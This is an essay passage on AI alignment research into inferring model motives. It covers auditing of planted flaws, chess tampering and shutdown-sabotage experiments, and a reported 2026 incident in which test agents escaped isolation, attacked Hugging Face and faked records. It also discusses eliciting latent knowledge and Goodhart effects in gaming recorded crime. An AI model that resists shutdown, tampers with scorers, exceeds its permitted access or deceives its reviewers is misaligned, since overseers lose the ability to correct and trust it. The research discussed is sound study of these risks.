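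### A flaw that somebody put there

Researchers plant flaws in language models because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains, nobody can be sure of the right answer when a flaw arises naturally. Without a right answer, they can't report a success rate. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

For one thing, everyone in an auditing game knows that there is something to look for. A developer who audits a new model doesn't, and has to worry about false alarms. On the sandbagging models that had defeated the ten methods, 33% of the adapter's reports mentioned something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of its reports on comparable models that had other faults. If a developer thought there was a 1% chance that her model was sandbagging, one such report would raise it to

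(0.01 × 0.33) / (0.01 × 0.33 + 0.99 × 0.158) ≈ 2%.

She could ask many times and see whether the rate was unusually high, but she would need to know what rate to expect from an innocent model of the same kind.

A planted flaw may also be easier to detect. Researchers usually add it at the end, with a short burst of training on one narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and readable part of the network. An objective that developed alongside everything else the model learned might be spread much more widely. Results from Shenoy and colleagues are consistent with this. The model reported a behaviour 22% to 26% of the time when they planted it after training the adapter, but 8% to 10% of the time when the behaviour was already in the model they trained the adapter on.

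A "model organism" is a model that researchers give a flaw so that they can study it. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that what interpretability researchers discover in such models depends strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained. A tool that works on one batch of model organisms may therefore fail on the next, and nobody knows which batch is most like models whose flaws arose without being planted.

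Some researchers try to make their models more realistic. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five models that misbehave only when the prompt suggests little oversight. One of them argues against shutting down or replacing AI systems, and presents its objections as practical concerns. This model is closer to the system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, but its designers could still state its flaw in one sentence, which might not be possible with an unplanned objective.

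A model might not even have a single objective. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds that models given narrow extra training contradict themselves when researchers repeatedly ask them the same questions. One model, trained on examples of cheating for reward, answered in one sample that its ultimate goal was to take control of any system it was part of. In another, it denied having any hidden goals, then described a secret protocol that sometimes made it mislead people. An auditor who saw only one of these answers would get a clear but possibly wrong picture of the model's motive.

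### Told to win

Outside the auditing games, investigators can usually see what a system did but have no answer key for checking their explanations of why it did it.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, set language models to play chess against Stockfish, a chess engine much too strong for them to beat. Some of the models tampered with the game. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 tried to tamper in 74% of its games and a DeepSeek model in 8%.

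Critics replied that the models had been told to win. A model that tampers may not care about the rules, or it may want to follow instructions and have misjudged how much freedom it had. Its behavior here would be the same in either case. "Trying to win" is a coarse description, as it was for AlphaGo, and here it covers everything from winning a fair game to getting a win recorded by any means. An experimenter could try to separate these objectives by telling the model explicitly that only legal moves count and seeing whether the tampering stops.

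It was also harder in some games than in others to tell whether the model had tried to cheat. Palisade counted unexpected moves as hacks too, because a model might be making them to confuse the engine. Summerfield and colleagues object that the model might just be playing badly. They accept that o3's record justifies the claim that it often tried to cheat. But we can't tell from the number of attempts, however high, which of the possible motives produced them.

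### Water bird

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make this part of a wider complaint. They compare research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird." Her trainers were thrilled, though nobody had worked out how often an ape signing more or less at random would produce something so apt. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who was raising a chimpanzee called Nim, later recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs each made. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was a string of requests for an orange, and he may have learned only that he would get the orange if he kept signing.

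In their view, the scheming research repeats these mistakes. Many of its claims rest on anecdotes. Its studies often lack a clear idea of what would count as scheming and a control condition, meaning a version of the experiment without the supposed cause. Researchers also describe the results in words like "willing" and "pretending," which assume that the model has beliefs and desires.

If a model is told both to solve as many problems as it can and to shut itself down, and it wavers, people may report that it tried to avoid shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. It would presumably waver too, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. The researchers want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they don't claim that it is impossible or even unlikely in future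 systems.

They also question whether a language model has motives of its own, since a prompt can make it play any number of characters. An actor who plays a gangster isn't more likely to be violent offstage. This is a fair warning against inferring too much from one contrived scenario, but a model that plays a thief while it has access to real accounts might really steal. Dennett's approach avoids some of the difficulty, because on his view there is little point in ascribing a motive based on one scenario if it predicts nothing about what the model does in the next.

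The complaint about controls is one that researchers can meet by running more experiments, and on shutdown several groups have done so.

### The maths problems

Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Some models, most often o3, sabotaged the shutdown and finished the problems. The alarming explanation is that these models wanted to survive.

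Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* rebuilt the test and varied what the model was told. The table shows how often Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight ahead and let the shutdown happen. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| That it might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
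| That complying mattered more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the problems | 100% |

(The measure is strict. A model that looked around first and then complied counted as having failed.)

If Gemini had resisted because it wanted to survive, the threat to wipe and replace it should have produced at least some resistance. It resisted in none of 1,000 runs, so the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearer instructions. Whenever Gemini had failed to comply in runs with a warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its work. The researchers conclude that most of the resistance came from conflicting instructions, but they don't rule out a mild preference for survival, which the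 test is too noisy to detect.

Palisade also tried clearer wording. In the strictest version, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, it told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction." Resistance fell but didn't disappear. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording, found it less effective than DeepMind's own, and took this as more evidence that small changes in instructions have large effects. Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials and finds the same sensitivity to instructions. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

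One result is hard to explain by ambiguous instructions. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 93% of the time, rising to 97% under stricter instructions. Palisade suggested survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible causes, but said that these "can't be the whole explanation." The DeepMind experiments didn't include Grok. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a week-long replication, leaves open whether resistance could return under DeepMind's clearer wording if the pressure to finish the task were higher.

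Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed about whether any of this was reassuring. One said that a model which resists shutdown to finish its task is doing what people had feared, because staying switched on is an instrumental goal. Clear instructions can forbid one such step, but people can't list them all in advance. Another replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task differs from coming out of training with a general tendency to preserve itself, and that the experiments gave no evidence of the second. A commenter on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* expected the difference between the two to be a matter of degree.

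More recent results are mixed. In April 2026 Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* reported Google DeepMind's finding that sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language, and in their tests Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of another AI in 99.7% of trials if the two had a friendly history. A wish to finish a task that the prompt had stressed can't explain that result.

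These experiments use the same approach as moving the walls of a maze. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) extends this approach. It tests whether a model wants power for its own sake by examining what the model would do when there is no task for power to help with. It tests for self-preservation by finding choices the model makes consistently, then adding a threat to the model's survival if it picks its usual option.

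None of this requires understanding a network's internals, but it does require the model to treat the situation as real, and Gemini often didn't. In 33% of the runs where it failed to comply, it produced text questioning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% among failures that followed a warning. If a model acts as it does because it treats the shutdown as a puzzle, neither resistance nor compliance reveals much about any wish to survive.

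### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to break in. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked, although the obvious motive was to steal the answers. They reached this judgment after six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

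To pass, an agent had to break into a program in a particular way and bring back a secret code as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended. Within hours the agents had found another way to work out the codes. But they thought the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the code by the wrong route. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing the codes in.

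Someone who knew all this and saw only what the agents did would have been baffled that they attacked another company for help with a test they could already pass. The attack makes sense only to an observer who knows what the agents wrongly believed. The investigators could get out of Dennett's circle of beliefs and desires by using the agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Wijk and colleagues had it for about 1,300 agent runs.

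Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labels showed 97 agents interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. They add that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want the records for reasons other than finding a solution.

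A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, offered the simpler reading that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. This fits most of what happened, but it fits less well with the agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One of these agents still had a lot of its budget left and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its own chances, so it may have thought it was giving up very little. Another reasoned that it should obey the collective. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain both, but the investigators had no mandate to look into how the behaviour arose.

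Some of Summerfield and colleagues' objections apply less here than to the chess study. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents, and their instructions named the only method that would count. An agent that joined in wasn't just following instructions, and many knew this. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Still, somebody picked these quotations from an enormous amount of text, and OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty verbatim passages of reasoning. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised the terms OpenAI had set. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

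The agents' own account of their reasons may not be reliable. Summerfield and colleagues cite experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer, but the model often left the hint out of its written reasoning. The agents in July were also keen to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries they had faked, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could find. But the agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning, and one of them doubted that anyone was logging it. Their reasoning is therefore probably better evidence than usual, though a system that expected people to read its reasoning might write something else.

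The investigators say they are unsure of their findings, because they had no time to check the motive labels closely and couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. The scorer looks like the best explanation for the agents' attacks, but the 60% figure is a rough estimate by a fallible reader.

None of these studies examined a model far more capable than its investigators. The AuditBench models were made from an older model than the one that investigated them. The models that tampered with the chess games did so because they were bad at chess, and the shutdown tests used simple maths problems. In each case a person could follow the reasoning if the model wrote it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closest to overwhelming their investigators, mainly because there were so many of them. Many transcripts were millions of *tokens* long, the word-sized pieces of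 text that language models read and write, and messages were hard to understand without a lot of context.

Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also behind about 5% of the attackers. Its accounts often favored the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had passed off a malicious change as harmless, and the AI analyst's account didn't make the deception clear. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first had made the episode sound too worrying, since the other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

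## If we knew the objective, could we judge whether it is a good one?

Suppose the investigators were right that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked. If OpenAI had known only this beforehand, probably nobody would have stopped the test. Many students want to know how their examiner marks, and nobody worries about it. The agents did harm because of how far they were willing to go to find out.

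This is a problem for the third premise of the argument from motives, that people can judge whether a system's objective is acceptable once they have found it.

Beren Millidge made a hopeful case for something close to this premise in 2024. He thought AI systems would probably keep their grasp of human values as they became more capable, because it is much easier to tell whether an imagined situation would be good than to find a way to bring it about. He points out that far more people criticise how things turn out than improve them, and that young children know very well what they want but are bad at getting it.

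He sees the same difference in how developers train AI systems, where the reward model is often a small layer on top of a large network that does most of the computation. He also draws on theory, where checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. And a judge who is unsure whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad and refuse it.

The small layer is weaker evidence for the third premise than it looks. It can be small because it draws on everything the network underneath has already learned. A person judging a machine that knows far more than she does has no such network to draw on.

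Her right to refuse is more valuable, but if she can understand only one proposal in a hundred, she will reject the other ninety-nine, including most of the work people built the machine to do. A competitor with lower standards will accept proposals that she rejects.

### Two replies to Millidge

Millidge wrote that very few human problems come from people mistaking bad situations for good ones. A sceptical reader on a forum objected that people differ wildly about what is good in many situations, and gave the example "Biden was a great president," or the same sentence about Trump. A defender of Millidge replied that the question was whether people misjudge things by their *own* values, and that two people who disagree about a president may both be judging correctly by theirs.

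This is a fair defence of Millidge, but it does little to support the third premise. A powerful system affects everybody, so it isn't enough that each person can tell whether she likes its objective. Millidge leaves open whose values developers should give a machine.

The sceptic also objected that people who agree on a *utility function*, which gives a number for how good each outcome is, still have to work out whether a particular action will do more good than harm. His examples included SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety. Someone can be sure of her values and still not know what the law would do. (The defender predicted that it would do almost nothing, good or bad. The governor vetoed it, so the prediction was never tested.) Or a machine might produce a million lines of code, with a claim that running it will produce a cure for cancer and do no harm. Everyone agrees that curing cancer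 is good, but it might be impossible to confirm that the code would do what was claimed.

This difficulty is easy to miss in chess because the rules settle who has won. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a response to Millidge and several others, Byrnes points out that AlphaZero could learn from a perfect judge of checkmate, and that theorem-proving programs can use Lean as a perfect judge of proofs. Nothing comparable exists for moral philosophy, law or military strategy, or for deciding how to use a powerful AI so that the future goes well. In those fields people rely on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together and make sense.

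Byrnes thinks highly of discernment. Mathematicians built modern mathematics without proof-checking software, and their judgment improved as they went. So people can judge objectives without an answer key, but they may not find out when they have judged badly, whereas a chess player who misreads a position loses the game.

### Objectives that fit in a sentence

"Obtain as many paperclips as possible" is easy to reject because a judge only has to think of one way of pursuing it that she would hate, such as melting down hospitals for their steel. She doesn't have to know whether the machine would choose that way.

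Some of the models that Palisade told to win a game of chess tampered with the game. "Win this game of chess" seems just as easy to accept, because the objective is small and the game will be over in an hour, but a person who approves it will probably think only of the usual ways of winning.

So one sentence may be enough to reject an objective but not to accept it, just as one theft could rule out the bank's system but a billion clean tests couldn't prove it safe. A judge can get the assurance she needs by limiting what the system can do. If a chess engine can only output legal moves, it can only win by playing chess, and she can safely approve its objective.

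### Affection, roughly translated

Most people would approve of a machine whose objective, as far as anyone can translate it, is to increase affection between neighbours. But the translation may be poor, just as "affection" is a poor translation of *jeong*, the Korean word for a feeling that grows slowly between people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, say that jeong sometimes mixes love with hate. A machine that maximized jeong might keep two families who can't stand each other living side by side for thirty years. Somebody who grew up with the word might foresee this, but anyone relying on the translation would have approved of a different objective from the one the machine has.

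In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim expects the gap between people and machines to be wider than the gap between two cultures, because people in every culture have families and want to survive. Some human values may have no equivalent in the machine's vocabulary. The machine may also represent things that people would care about but that nobody has put into a language people understand. One of these things could make an objective good or terrible, and a judge wouldn't know to ask about it.

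Hewitt and colleagues propose that people and machines share new words. They taught a language model new words without changing its existing weights. One of these words stood for the model's own standard for a good answer, and by using it in prompts they could learn what kinds of answers met that standard. This is a small step towards judging a machine's values in its own terms.

Hewitt and colleagues also recommend the new words as a guard against wishful thinking. OpenAI found a single unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron." Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The same caution applies to an objective that researchers have translated as "keep people safe." The machine's concept may match the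 human one in every case they have checked but differ in cases they haven't.

New words may not be necessary, since Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description in ordinary language may exist for any concept, though it could be very long. A judge who has to read forty pages to learn what a machine wants may still reach the right verdict, but not quickly. Hewitt and colleagues' other new words stood for simple things, such as the length and variety of answers, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work for a concept as foreign as a superhuman machine's might be.

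### The diamond on the pedestal

People can avoid some of this trouble by asking only about things they already have words for. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through the case of the guarded diamond. In their example, an AI system runs a building full of sensors and machinery. It considers many sequences of actions and predicts what a camera in the room would show after each. Most are too complicated for a person to follow, but she can watch the predicted video, see whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and approve or disapprove. The system learns to predict her verdicts and looks for actions she would approve of.

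This is a small example of the argument from motives. Her objective is simple, and she hopes she can judge the result without having to judge the plan. Her method fails if the system fakes the diamond or the video. A commenter on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, explained that a system might prefer to do this because controlling what a camera shows is easier than controlling everything else.

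Suppose one in a billion action sequences would stop a particular burglar, and one in a million would make the camera show a diamond whether or not it was stolen. If the system picks the first sequence it finds that produces a good video, the odds are a thousand to one that the video is fake.

Yet the system's predictions are accurate, so it must in some sense have worked out that the diamond will be gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train it to report this. Ajeya Cotra, replying in the same discussion, said they hoped to succeed even if no human could understand *how* the diamond disappeared, as long as people could understand the outcome. If the thief exploited a fact about transistors that nobody knows, the owner would still understand the answer "no" when she asked whether her diamond was there.

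It is difficult to get an honest answer from the system. Developers can train it to answer questions about simple cases, where they know what happened, but two different ways of answering would do equally well in training. The system could translate what it has worked out into human terms, or it could work out what a person would believe after watching the video. If people can't detect a theft from the video, the system would say the diamond is gone if it used the first method and safe if it used the second.

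Christiano and colleagues considered a series of possible remedies and described a way each might fail. The hardest cases again involve unfamiliar concepts. For example, if the system tracks the world atom by atom, nothing in its model may correspond neatly to "diamond." They also worry that if an agent cares about something simple in its own model, even people who could inspect that model might be unable to tell whether the agent's proposed actions were dangerous.

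In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists that would work in every case. Researchers are still defining the problem. In June 2026 Friedl and four co-authors published a formal account of what it would mean for a system to report its beliefs honestly.

### An agent told to reduce crime

Suppose a city knows for certain that its AI agent wants less crime. Should the city let it carry out any plan it likes?

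The agent could be wrong about the facts. It might send patrols to the streets where victims call the police most often, although the worst-affected people live elsewhere and have given up calling. Its plan could also reduce crime but do other damage. A permanent curfew would probably reduce burglary, but it would also close the theatres. A commenter on another forum thought there was no sharp line between reducing crime through education or lead cleanup and reducing crime by rewiring people's brains so that they always obey the law. An agent that wanted only less crime would have no reason to stop short of the rewiring.

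Cities can't count all their crimes, though, so the agent's instructions would more likely be to reduce *recorded* crime. The number of recorded crimes is

R = C × r,

where *C* is the number of crimes and *r* is the share that gets into the records. Say there are 10,000 crimes a year and 40% are recorded, which makes 4,000. If the agent prevents 500 crimes, the figure falls to 3,800. If it makes reporting so tedious that only 30% get recorded, the figure falls to 3,000, though it has prevented nothing. Even if criminals notice and commit 1,000 more crimes, the figure will be only 3,300, so by this measure the agent has done better than if it had prevented 500.

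An agent that did its job well could look like a failure. If it reduced the number of crimes to 9,000 and earned enough trust that victims reported half of them, recorded crime would rise to 4,500.

Police forces have had similar problems. The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse built a mathematical model of managers monitoring officials by numbers. In the model, even officials who care about the public interest can end up concentrating on work that doesn't serve it. So an observer could read these officials' motives correctly, approve of them, and still be wrong about what they would do. Eckhouse also looked for signs that police had altered their figures. Departments can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded," meaning they have concluded it didn't happen, but they can't do this with other violent crimes. She used this difference to measure manipulation.

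Some offences are even easier to keep out of the records. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a study by the economist Canice Prendergast of what he calls "drive and wave" policing, in which officers disengage from their work. Burglary victims usually call the police, which creates a record, but drug offences and prostitution often come to light only if an officer sees them. An agent that wanted fewer recorded drug offences could therefore send the patrols elsewhere.

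A person can see what is wrong with the objective "reduce recorded crime" without reading the agent's plan, but only if she knows how crimes get into the records. Otherwise she would probably think the objective was fine.

The gap between crime and recorded crime also matters more as the agent becomes more capable. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) discusses how a measure that can help improve a system becomes useless or harmful when people optimize for it too hard. Recorded crime may be a decent guide for a police chief with limited time and imagination. Christiano and colleagues imagine a much more capable system, Cakey, whose developers train it to bake cakes that people rate from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever.

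### When the objective is enough

Suppose instead the city discovers that its agent wants the officials who oversee it to hold false beliefs about what it is doing. The city can switch the agent off without first going through the patrol schedule. A plan serves this objective only if it misleads the people who review it, so a favorable review should not reassure the city. The diamond's owner is in a similar position if an honest system tells her that the video is false. Christiano and colleagues point out that she can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works or anything else about what the system is thinking.

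Trying to deceive people can be harmless if they have agreed to it, as when a bank might ask an AI system to try to fool its guards as an exercise. The officials also have to be right that the agent wants to deceive them, which may have taken months to establish. Once they know, they can judge the objective almost immediately, without any knowledge of policing.

People who disagree about presidents can also agree that a machine should not aim to stop people from switching it off or to take power away from them, because either would leave them less able to correct any other mistake. Christiano and colleagues hope to use this agreement in judging a machine's plans for the distant future. A judge would ask more ordinary questions, such as whether people were safe and could still make up their own minds later, without having to decide what the best future looks like.

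Approving an objective can also take little work if the objective is limited, people understand every word of it, and the system can act only in ways they have thought of. A chess engine that can only make legal moves meets these conditions. The city's agent doesn't, even if its objective really is to reduce crime, so someone still has to read the patrol schedule.
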